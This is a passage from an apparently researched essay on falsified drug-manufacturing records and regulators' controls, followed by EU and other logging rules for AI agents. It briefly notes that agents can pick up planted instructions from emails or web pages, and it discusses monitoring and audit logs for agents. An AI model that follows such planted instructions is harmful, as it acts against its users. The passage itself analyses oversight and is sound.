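**Management and incentives.** All four regulators hold senior managers responsible for data integrity. The FDA says they should create a "quality culture" in which employees report problems promptly, but it gives the subject only a few sentences. The MHRA warns about behaviour that performance indicators encourage. The WHO says a firm's policies should cover preventing commercial, political and financial pressure, but doesn't explain how to prevent it.

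PIC/S devotes a chapter to the subject and warns about incentives for productivity beyond what a process can deliver. If a process makes eight good batches in ten and managers reward staff for ten, staff have a reason to record the two failures as passes. The chapter also distinguishes "open" workplaces, where junior staff can challenge their superiors, from "closed" ones, where reporting a failure is harder. A closed workplace may need more second-person review and a confidential way to reach senior management. Staff also need a way to report senior managers. PIC/S cautions against severe punishment, which can stop other employees from telling investigators what they know.

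This advice fits the Able case, where chemists risked their jobs if a batch failed, better than any rule about passwords does. But it is hard to enforce. PIC/S concedes that inspectors may not be able to report a deficiency in an organisation's behaviour. For example, an inspector who can cite a shared login may have no rule to cite against a production target.

PIC/S also considers dishonesty when it grades deficiencies. Fraud and falsification by a manufacturer are "critical", the highest grade. Bad practice without fraud can rank lower. For example, a poorly designed system in which staff record data on scraps of paper to copy later would normally be a "major" deficiency.

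### Which controls stop a falsifier?

For paper forms, PIC/S aims to reduce the risk of falsification "by ordinary means", which it defines as methods that need no specialist fraud skills. For electronic data, the MHRA prefers access rights that prevent unauthorised changes, but accepts an audit trail where prevention is not possible. The table applies each control to an analyst who cheats alone and to one who cheats with help from managers or reviewers.

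| Control | Analyst acting alone | Analyst with help from managers or reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted rights and independent administrators | Cannot delete files or reset the clock | Needs an administrator to cooperate |
| Individual logins | Leaves a name on each change | Can use a colleague's password on a manager's orders |
| Saving each injection automatically | Cannot discard a result by closing it | Leaves the failing file for an outside inspector |
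| Numbered forms, reconciled after use | Leaves a missing or spoiled form to explain | Can get a spare form from whoever issues them |
| Keeping invalidated and reprocessed results | Leaves every attempt in the file | Can get approval for a weak excuse, but the failing result remains |
| Keeping files that a reviewer can reprocess | Leaves evidence of a redrawn baseline | Leaves the same evidence for an inspector |
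| Audit trail review | Risks discovery before the batch is released | Faces no obstacle if the reviewer signs anyway |
| Formal investigation of tips | Faces an inquiry if a colleague speaks up | Can rely on managers to run a weak inquiry |

Only access limits and automatic saving block an analyst's actions, and only within the software they cover. Most of the other controls leave evidence that someone has to read. The reviews and investigations depend on the honesty and skill of the people who carry them out.

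At Able, a rule requiring reviewers to read audit trails would have changed little, because reviewers often took part in the fraud. But the software's saved files revealed it. Preserving the original data is still useful when managers are dishonest, provided an outsider eventually examines it.

These controls are little help if the information is false from the start. PIC/S notes that a chromatograph's results depend on how the analyst prepared the sample and what weight the analyst entered. If the vial contains a different company's drug, as in the generic drug scandal, the software will still save the false test. It also can't save anything from a chromatograph that staff have taken off the site, as they did at Fresenius Kabi.

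PIC/S offers some help with this problem when a drug maker pays a contractor to make or test its products. The drug maker can test the same material itself and compare the results, and it can look for repeated data sets or results that vary less than real measurements should. It can also monitor the data in real time by having the contractor work on the drug maker's computer system, as long as the monitoring staff cannot alter the data. The customer then becomes a second writer with its own reasons to want accurate results. A firm that tests its own products has no customer making these checks.

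### Can audit-trail review become a ritual?

A chromatography laboratory produces far more entries than anyone can read carefully. Apotex had tens of thousands of injection results for one tablet's dissolution tests alone. When a batch is waiting for release, a reviewer may just scroll through the entries and sign. The MHRA asks reviewers to record the date and whether they found any problems, but a reviewer can write "no issues" every time. The firm then has a signed procedure and a signed review without a real check, which is checkbox compliance again. Ipca's staff did read audit trails, but classed nothing they found as critical.

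Randomly checking a small share of the entries does not solve the problem. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 injections a year and analysts manipulate 20. A reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰) of seeing any of the 20, and might not recognise it as manipulated.

The regulators' answer is review by exception. Software searches all the entries and lists only the abnormal ones, such as interrupted runs, manual baselines, or samples that an analyst injected but never reported. The reviewer can then concentrate on a short list. The MHRA and PIC/S call this list an exception report and require the firm to validate the search by showing that it finds what it should. The FDA does not mention exception reports, but it expects a firm's method of audit-trail review to ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven".

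The FDA does not explain how to prove it. PIC/S suggests that auditors recheck a sample of data that reviewers have already approved, choosing some audit trails at random and others by risk. An FDA inspector effectively did this at Ipca and found serious manipulation in audit trails that the company's staff had already reviewed. A firm could also plant known manipulations in a test copy of its data and count how many the software and the reviewer catch. If they catch three out of ten, the signatures on earlier reviews give little assurance.

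Proof of this kind can expose a lazy review, but the search finds only what its designers thought to look for. A search for unreported samples would have missed the injections that Micro Labs labelled as standards. At Fresenius Kabi, the written procedure allowed analysts to interrupt runs, so a search for breaches of procedure would not have flagged the interruptions. The firm also chooses the search terms, so at Able, the vice president who directed the false entries could have decided what the search left out.

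## 2015 to 2026: did enforcement make drug records more honest?

By 2021, regulators had published guidance on the controls inspectors expected, and the FDA's public letters showed what happened to firms that lacked them. If guidance and punishment worked, false records should have become rarer. Analysts usually judge this by counting the warning letters that cite data integrity, but their counts differ widely, even for the same year.

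### Counting the letters

Barbara Unger, a consultant who reviews FDA warning letters each year, has one of the longest-running counts of those that cite data-integrity faults. In *An Analysis Of 2018 FDA Warning Letters Citing Data Integrity Failures* (2019), she counted four to six a year from 2008 to 2013. The number rose to 10 in 2014, 15 in 2015, 41 in 2016 and 56 in 2017, then fell to 42 in 2018. Those 42 were 49% of the 85 warning letters the FDA sent to drug makers that year, excluding compounding pharmacies.

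The share looks much smaller seven years later. In *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025) also reviewed 85 letters, which the FDA had posted between January 1 and December 9, 2025, and found data-integrity concerns in 15%. The two reviews may not have counted the same thing, so the drop of two thirds may not mean that the problem shrank by that much.

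The number of FDA letters citing data-integrity problems depends heavily on the counting method. For fiscal year 2019, an FDA officer counted 32 of 99 letters, or 32%, according to RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*. The data firm Redica counted 52 of about 112, or 46%. Both counts left out compounding pharmacies.

One likely cause is that the FDA rarely uses the phrase "data integrity" in a letter unless the violations are egregious, as Redica notes elsewhere, so a keyword search misses many cases. Redica's analyst looked for a wider set of faults, including unread audit trails, discarded paper originals and test runs stopped without adequate reason. If the FDA faults a firm for releasing batches without reading their production records, one analyst might file the letter under data integrity, since nobody checked the records, and another under quality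 control.

Rathore, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FDA Warning Letters*, sorted the CGMP letters of 2010 to 2020 by type of violation. They put 21% under "documentation practices (data integrity)", 26% under process validation and 15% under quality control. If they put each letter under one main heading, a letter about both false records and poor validation could have counted toward only one of these percentages.

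The share of warning letters that involve data integrity also depends on how many letters are counted in total. For 2018, *Analysis of the 2018 US FDA Current Good Manufacturing Practices Warning Letters* counts 61 CGMP letters, while Unger counts 85. For 2016, Redica gives a data-integrity share of almost 80%, while Unger's is below 49%. Redica used fiscal years, and Unger may have included compounding pharmacies in the 2016 total.

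Pazhayattil and colleagues also found that data-integrity concerns appeared in 60% of letters to Indian sites, 21% of those to Chinese sites and 10% of those to American sites. They suggest that data integrity may be a systemic problem in some regions.

The numbers behind these percentages are small. Fifteen percent of 85 is 13 letters. American sites received 59% of the letters, or about 50, so their 10% is about five. The smallest numbers that give China's 21% are three letters out of 14. That leaves at most five of the 13 for India, so its 60% must be three out of five. If one of those three letters had been about something else, India's figure would have been 40%.

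### What a count of letters measures

The COVID-19 pandemic was an accidental test of how much the count depends on inspections. The FDA stopped most on-site visits and relied more on documents that it requested from firms and on products that it tested itself. RAPS reports these figures from the agency:

| Fiscal year | Letters to drug makers | Letters that followed an on-site inspection | Letters that cited data integrity |
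|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99 | Not stated | 32 |
| 2020 | 81 | 79 (97.5%) | 24 |
| 2021 | 82 | 22 (26.8%) | 5 |

The total number of letters hardly changed between 2020 and 2021, but the number of data-integrity cases fell by about 80%. Much of that fall probably came from a change in the kind of letters sent, not from analysts becoming more honest. Many of the 2021 letters concerned contaminated or substandard hand sanitizer, and letters to Mexican sites rose from three to 43. Testing a bottle of sanitizer can show that the product is bad, but not whether the maker's records are false. If all the data-integrity cases came from inspections, they accounted for 30% of inspection-based letters in 2020 and 23% in 2021, a much smaller fall.

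The earlier rise in data-integrity letters might likewise reflect old practices that inspectors were seeing for the first time. A PricewaterhouseCoopers report, summarised in FDAnews' *Surge in Data Integrity Issues Linked to Increased FDA Inspections*, found a strong correlation between these letters and more FDA inspections in India and China. It counted 29 such letters from 2010 to 2015, 28 of them to companies outside the United States.

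After the pandemic, FDA inspections rose from 522 in fiscal year 2022 to 972 in 2024, and the agency sent more letters. *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the agency attributed the 2024 increase in letters largely to the additional inspections. Inspections grew by 27% that year and inspection-based letters by 21%, so these figures give no sign that plants got worse.

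The rate per inspection is a fairer measure. In 2024, 13% of FDA inspections in India ended in the agency's most serious category, compared with 7% in China and 2% in Europe. These rates cover every kind of quality fault, and the FDA still chose which plants to visit.

The FDA also changes which firms it pursues. Craven (2024) reports in *Data integrity is 'biggest issue' for drug, API firms during inspections* that 88% of the 60 CGMP letters sent by May 2024 concerned over-the-counter drugs. In the 2025 letters, the most common violation was failing to test the identity of ingredients, found in 49 of the 85. Firms that don't test their ingredients have no test results to falsify, so as the FDA turned to small makers of creams and remedies, the share of letters about false data could fall even if large laboratories were behaving as before. Still, the FDA compliance officer whom Craven quotes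 called data integrity the biggest issue that investigators identify in the field.

Totals that cover every kind of warning letter are even less useful. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) counted 303 letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal year 2025, up 59% from the year before. Only 135 followed an inspection, and 143 came from reviews of websites, labels and promotional material. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2025) attributes much of the growth to letters about telehealth companies' claims for compounded drugs.

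### Unannounced inspections abroad

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants, building on a pilot programme in India and China. It already inspected American plants without warning, but foreign firms often had weeks to prepare. Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reports, from the agency's release, that the FDA carries out about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year. It had found deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign firms often had advance notice.

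The comparison covers food as well as medicines, and the agency doesn't choose plants at random. Redica's 2019 figures for drug makers show the opposite pattern. The FDA carried out 698 inspections in the United States and 966 abroad, and sent 32 data-integrity letters to American firms and 20 to foreign ones. That is about 4.6 letters per hundred inspections at home and 2.1 abroad. These rates are rough because letters often follow an inspection from the previous year. The American figure also reflects a push against makers of over-the-counter drugs.

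The case for surprise inspections doesn't depend on these ratios. Managers at Fresenius Kabi Oncology's Kalyani plant cleared out computers and records before inspectors arrived, which they could not have done if the visit had been unannounced. Surprise helps less when staff falsify records as they go, because the false records are already in place when inspectors arrive. Surprise inspections also require enough inspectors, and FDA officials told reporters that staff cuts had made it harder to keep up. If the programme finds more falsification, the number of letters will rise again, but that will not mean firms have become less honest.

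### What firms did after a warning

Firms that the FDA had already warned provide a more direct test of deterrence. In 2014 the FDA cited USV, an Indian drug maker, for backdating records at its Mumbai plant. USV hired a consultant, and the agency listed seven points for the consultant to address. In March 2017 the FDA sent USV another letter, about data-integrity violations at its Daman plant, according to RAPS's *FDA Warns Two Drugmakers in China and India*. Apotex Research, whose trial injections the FDA had criticised after a 2014 inspection, appears again in Unger's list of data-integrity letters for 2018.

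These cases show that a warning is not always enough, but they do not show how often warnings work, because a firm that reforms after its first letter receives no second one and does not appear in the record again.

Newer cases look much like the old ones. In early 2025 the FDA published a letter to Tyche Industries, another Indian company, where operators admitted making up temperatures for a drying oven that was switched off. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that managers from production, quality assurance and quality control, who should have caught the operators, had also helped create a backdated calculation sheet to show investigators.

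Around the same time, the agency published a letter to Jagsonpal Pharmaceuticals, which had turned inspectors away from its plant in Rajasthan on March 15, 2024. RAPS's *Warning letters issued for cGMP violations* says the company let them in five days later but gave them limited documentation. The 2012 law on obstructed inspections had been in force for more than a decade.

Inspectors have applied the method that worked in laboratories to the production floor. At a company called Apollo, they compared batch records with the readings stored in a machine's control panel and found that the two did not match. Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data* reports that an import alert followed four months after the inspection, and a warning letter a week later.

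### China's self-check order

In July 2015 China's drug regulator ordered the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own clinical trial data and report back within about a month. The FDA had not issued such an order. Companies could withdraw an application, but they faced penalties if inspectors found false data. Over the following months they withdrew more than a thousand.

Warning letters cover plants that inspectors chose, whereas the Chinese order covered nearly every application in a queue, so it comes closer to measuring how common unreliable records were. But a withdrawal doesn't prove that a company falsified its data. Some companies had probably lost the original records or run trials too weak to survive an inspection, and others may have decided that an old product was not worth the trouble. The order does show that many companies would not defend their own data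 once they expected someone to check it.

Unger notes that failures at two contract laboratories, GVK and Semler, affected trial data for hundreds of products, and that sponsors frequently have to repeat such studies at another site. The FDA now keeps a public page, *Notifications on Data Integrity*, for cases where it has concerns about multiple studies that support approved drugs.

### Akorn and the price of unreliable data

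In April 2017 Fresenius Kabi, the parent of the Kalyani plant's owner, agreed to buy Akorn, an American generic drug maker, for about $4.3 billion. Later that year, Fresenius received anonymous letters alleging that Akorn's product data were unreliable. The merger agreement gave Fresenius access to Akorn's facilities and records, and it sent its own investigators.

In October 2018, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Fresenius could abandon its purchase of Akorn. He found that Akorn's data-integrity failures made the company worth far less than it had represented. He put the cost of the repairs and delays at about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's value under the deal. He also found that a senior quality executive had knowingly sent the FDA false data about an antibiotic. Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision that December. Akorn filed for bankruptcy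 in 2020 and closed in 2023.

This loss was far larger than any penalty in the earlier cases, including Ranbaxy's. A buyer also has a strong reason to investigate carefully, because it inherits any problems it misses. But this check exists only when a firm is for sale, and Fresenius's investigation, like the FDA's at Able and Ranbaxy, began with a tip from insiders.

### When punishment causes a shortage

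In November 2022, FDA inspectors at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in Sanand, in the Indian state of Gujarat, found a truck full of bags of torn and shredded documents. They also learned that an analyst had poured acid over torn balance printouts in a bin. This was nearly ten years after the torn records at Wockhardt.

Intas stopped production. The plant had provided about half of the American supply of cisplatin, a cheap and essential cancer drug. Hospitals ran short of it, then of carboplatin, which doctors often use instead. In a May 2023 National Comprehensive Cancer Network survey of 27 large American cancer centres, 93% reported a shortage of carboplatin and 70% a shortage of cisplatin. The FDA allowed a Chinese company, Qilu, to import cisplatin that the agency had not approved for the American market.

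Some patients received a lower dose or a different drug because a factory had destroyed records. It is hard to say whether Intas's product would have been better for them, because the shredded papers might have shown that. Enforcement is also limited when a few plants make most of a drug, because the regulator can't shut one without harming patients, and the plant's managers know it. The FDA often exempts scarce drugs from an import alert, sometimes on condition that an outside laboratory tests each batch. Patients keep their medicine, and any outside testing provides a second set of results, but the firm's punishment is lighter.

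### Does a false record mean a bad drug?

Firms caught with unreliable records often reply that their products met specifications. If they are right, strict enforcement causes shortages and improves only the records.

Some evidence supports them. FDA scientists (Fisher and colleagues, 2020) tested 252 samples of difficult-to-make tablets and capsules that they had collected from the American market, and all met the standards for uniform dose and dissolution. A study of this size can rule out widespread failure but not a small number of bad batches. If one batch in 200 were defective and each sample came from a different batch, all 252 would still pass 28% of the time (0.995²⁵²).

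Patient outcomes give some reason to doubt that records became more honest. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) matched generic drugs made in India with equivalent ones made in the United States. The Indian versions had 54% more reports of serious adverse events, meaning hospitalisation, disability or death. But the study compared countries and did not measure which plants kept honest records. The gap could instead come from ingredients, equipment or pressure on prices, and doctors' reports of side effects are incomplete.

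So neither study tests the claim directly. A direct test would compare recalls, or independent test results, between plants that inspectors cited for false data and similar plants that they inspected and cleared.

Some individual cases do connect false records to bad drugs. The batch at Tyche with the invented oven temperatures later failed its limits for leftover solvent, which drying is supposed to remove. At Able, staff had reported passing results for tablets that failed their tests. False data is unlikely to be harmless in general, because analysts rarely need to falsify a result that passes. Still, at least some false records describe good drugs, as at Industrial Bio-Test. Without a reliable record, nobody can sort the good batches from the bad, so neither a firm's defence nor the FDA's suspicion can be proved.

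### Purolea and the records an AI wrote

In October 2025 FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic products, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. They found insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company also told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), is dated April 2, 2026. According to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, it was the agency's first to concern AI.

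The FDA cited Purolea for failing to review what the agents produced, but did not object to the drafting itself. It relied on an existing rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures, so it needed no new regulation, just as it had not needed Part 11 at Able. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of drafting, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

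The investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably gives the intended product. According to the FDA's letter, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it.

That reply points to a weakness in the remedy. A reviewer can find every line of a specification sensible, but will notice a missing requirement only if they already know the rules. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes the lawyer Kalie Richardson, who thought that nobody at the firm "knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong." A signature from someone without that knowledge would meet the letter's requirement for human review without improving the documents.

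Purolea is a small firm with basic failings, and the FDA did not accuse it of faking data. The documents at issue were instructions for making drugs, whereas the earlier scandals mostly concerned records of what someone had done. A count of letters containing the phrase "data integrity" would also miss this one, even though the FDA found that nobody had reviewed the batch records before release.

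### Europe's draft rules

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S published draft rules for drug plants: a revised Annex 11 on computerised systems, a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, and a revised chapter on documentation. The regulators took comments until October 7. GMP Publishing's *EMA* summarises the inspectors' work plan, which set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for all three. The drafts were still in progress on November 25, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, so the final wording may differ.

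The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11* turns several lessons from the warning letters into explicit rules. A shared account that can change data is itself a data-integrity violation. The system must log each alarm's name and time, and who acknowledged it, when and why, in a log that ordinary users can't edit. Where possible, results should pass between systems through a tested connection instead of being copied by hand. If staff do type in a critical figure, the software should warn them when it looks implausible. That would catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a small change like the one to the sample weight at Able.

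The draft also covers software run by an outside service. The drug maker remains fully responsible for the service, must be able to produce and explain the documentation at its own site, and needs a contract that lets it keep control of its data when it stops using the service.

Europe's draft Annex 22 is stricter about AI than the FDA was with Purolea. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, explains that the draft allows only fixed models, which always give the same output for the same input, in work that directly affects patients, product quality or data integrity. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used" there. Writing a drug's specifications would probably count as such work, so the draft would probably have barred Purolea's agents even if a careful reviewer had checked their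 output.

Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many commenters want that ban replaced with rules that vary with the risk and the safeguards, and that the European Medicines Agency planned a workshop on the question for the end of June. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments and Annex 11 about 2,900.

The draft lets a firm do less testing of a model that advises a human operator if the firm treats the operator as part of the process. In return, the firm must train the operators, monitor whether they perform consistently and keep records of their reviews, possibly of every output. This requires more than a signature, because the firm has to show that the reviewer is competent.

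Bhandari describes why that may still fall short. A client had built an AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each rating. Each one looked reasonable, but when Bhandari's review compared several months of ratings by site, one packaging plant had received nothing above medium. The model had learned from a plant that made sterile products, so it scored a problem low when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Some of the packaging problems should have been rated high, but the quality team couldn't see the pattern because it approved ratings one at a time.

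## 2021 to 2026: the logging duties written for AI systems

Unlike Europe's draft rules on AI in drug plants, the European Union's AI Act covers many industries. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with the Act's logging requirement for high-risk systems, because legislators postponed it in July.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 delay

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required automatic logs. It told the system's provider and its user (the "deployer" in the final Act) to keep the logs for an appropriate period. The final Act added a minimum of six months.

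According to European Sources Online, political agreement on the Act came in December 2023 and publication on July 12, 2024. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. But the technical standards that firms needed and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators wrote that these delays risked significantly increasing costs.

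The new deadlines are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The FDA narrowed Part 11 six years after it took effect, when firms could say from experience which parts cost too much. The EU amended the AI Act before any firm had tried to comply, and it left the wording of the logging articles unchanged. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may still limit the Act's requirements there, including those on logs.

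Under the amendment, a company that puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches an agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without the required log. The exemption may not last long, because developers often replace an agent's model or rewrite its harness, but the authorities will have to decide which of these changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

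### What the log must contain and who must keep it

The main rule, reproduced on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, providers monitor the system after sale, and deployers monitor it in use.

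The article does not list the events that would serve these purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. By comparison, the American rule on batch records lists thirteen kinds of entry.

The Act sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database from a distance. Its log must contain:

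- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data behind each match
- the people who verified the result

The log needs to contain the input only when the search found a match. This keeps the faces of many passers-by out of storage, but an auditor cannot use the log to check whether the system missed someone. A drug laboratory, in contrast, must keep complete data from all its tests.

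Article 12 covers the design of the system. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer, respectively, to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation, which describes how it built and tested the system, for ten years.

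A six-month retention period is short compared with the time drug inspectors needed. The FDA reached Ipca's plant about 13 months after an analyst cut a test short there. If Ipca had kept its audit trails for only six months, the entry for that test would have been gone. A deployer whose system makes important decisions may have to keep logs for longer, but the deployer is the first to judge whether it must.

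Who controls the log depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on the provider's servers, the provider usually has the full log and the customer may see only a summary. If it runs on the customer's own computers, the provider may have no log. The AI Act requires the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the marked-up consolidated text in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

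No article expressly requires deployers to keep logging on. However, they must follow the system's instructions and monitor the system based on them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Turning off a log that the instructions call for would probably break both duties.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so acting alone for days does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

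A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also be high-risk because its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The table applies these two tests to some examples.

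| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Employment is a listed area |
| Copies applicants' addresses into a database | Probably exempt | This is a narrow procedural task |
| Performs a safety function in a medical device | High-risk if the device needs outside assessment | The agent is a safety component |
| Writes software or pays invoices for a company | Usually not high-risk | Neither task is in a listed area |
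| Writes procedures for a drug plant, as Purolea's agents did | Probably not high-risk | The list of products includes medical devices but not medicines |

The exemption in the second row covers systems in a listed area that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people (automatically evaluates them from their personal data) never qualifies. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt, and must document the decision, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. An exempt agent has no logging duty under the Act, so a wrong assessment would remove the record that might have exposed the mistake.

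A company can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If it buys a general office assistant and sets it to rank job applicants, it changes the system's intended purpose. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, including logging, for a harness it did not write. The original provider normally has to help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

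The amendment took factory machines and robots out of the Act's direct scope and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 19, which covers the provider's logs, but not Article 26, which covers the deployer's. A factory that uses an AI-controlled robot may therefore have no equivalent duty to keep the robot's logs.

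### How authorities can obtain the log

In 1977 the FDA had no power to demand even a list of the studies that Industrial Bio-Test had run. European authorities will have more power, because Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs it controls when the authority makes a reasoned request. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities too, but it does not mention handing over logs.

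The EU's general law on product inspection already allows unannounced visits. The European Commission's *Article 74* page adds that authorities may use some of their inspection powers remotely. Providers must give authorities full access to documentation and training data where the authorities need it for their work. Authorities can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient.

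The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That would cover many of the agents large AI developers sell. According to the enacted text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to retain data, which matters because companies may otherwise delete their logs after six months. If a company refuses an inspection the office has ordered, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

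These powers are broader than those the FDA had when it first dealt with electronic records. But they help only if the log recorded what happened, and the Act leaves most details of what must be logged to standards.

### The standards that are meant to fill in the detail

European authorities presume that a firm complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A firm can use another method but must document how it meets the requirements. Most firms will probably follow the standard, so its list of fields may matter more in practice than Article 12.

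The European bodies' draft on logging is prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. ISO and IEC have worked on a separate text, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers common logging capabilities for AI systems and a shared way of describing events, for firms to use alongside their own risk assessment. An international standard does not by itself create the legal presumption. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 12 and on the deployer's duties.

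A March 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, covers how to authenticate agents. It lists fields that an audit record must contain, including the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time. The draft requires records to be tamper-evident but leaves the log with the organisation that runs the agent. Like all such drafts, it is not binding.

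In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still consulting. In early 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for advice on how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to tie each action to a human authorisation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that NIST has also requested information on agent security and plans to publish further guidance on controls.

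A seal, usually a hash chain or a signature, is the common way to make a log tamper-evident. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, the codes that follow no longer match. Article 12 does not require a seal. The Act's cybersecurity article requires high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised third parties, but a provider that edits its own log is not a third party.

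### Proposals written for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures: identifiers showing which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs of selected inputs and outputs that investigators can read after an incident. It treated the amount of detail in the logs as a choice, since a fuller log gives investigators more information but intrudes more on users. It also warned that the three measures could concentrate power in the companies that collect the data.

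By 2026 the idea had appeared in an international document. Bengio and colleagues published the Singapore Consensus in July, following a meeting in May, with contributions from more than 100 people from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The third, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards.

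The report recommends much more detailed logging than the AI Act requires. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. Deployers should protect the log, make tampering evident and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep their separate logs consistent.

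| Text | What to record | Seal | Who keeps the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; set fields only for remote biometric identification | Not required | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls |
| IETF draft | Agent, user, resource, action, decision, time | Required | The organisation running the agent |
| Singapore Consensus | Inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning | Recommended | Developers build the log and deployers protect it |

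Bengio and colleagues overstate what the law requires when they write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Among the government texts they cite, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs but not tamper evidence or that level of detail. China's cybersecurity standards committee asks operators to log system and user activity, and the country's computer emergency centre has called for a complete log audit mechanism for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The more demanding ideas come mostly from companies. IBM has proposed tying every action to a cryptographic chain of evidence, and OpenAI has suggested an action ledger that lets users check what an agent did without approving each step.

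Even a detailed log can fail to show who was responsible for an action. An agent may receive a request from one person, use a credential that belongs to the company and pass part of the job to a second agent. The outside service receives only the credential, much as an auditor at VUAB Pharma saw only the login the whole laboratory shared. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on this problem. They argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

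Their scheme describes each tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of the delegation, the time and session, and the evidence of where the instructions came from. The last item is useful because an agent can pick up instructions from an email or web page it reads. Without that evidence, an investigator could see that an agent sent a file to a stranger but not whether the instruction came from the user or an email.

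### The United States

No US federal or state law appears to impose a general duty to log the actions of AI agents. The best-known state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal mainly with the safety plans and incident reports of large developers.

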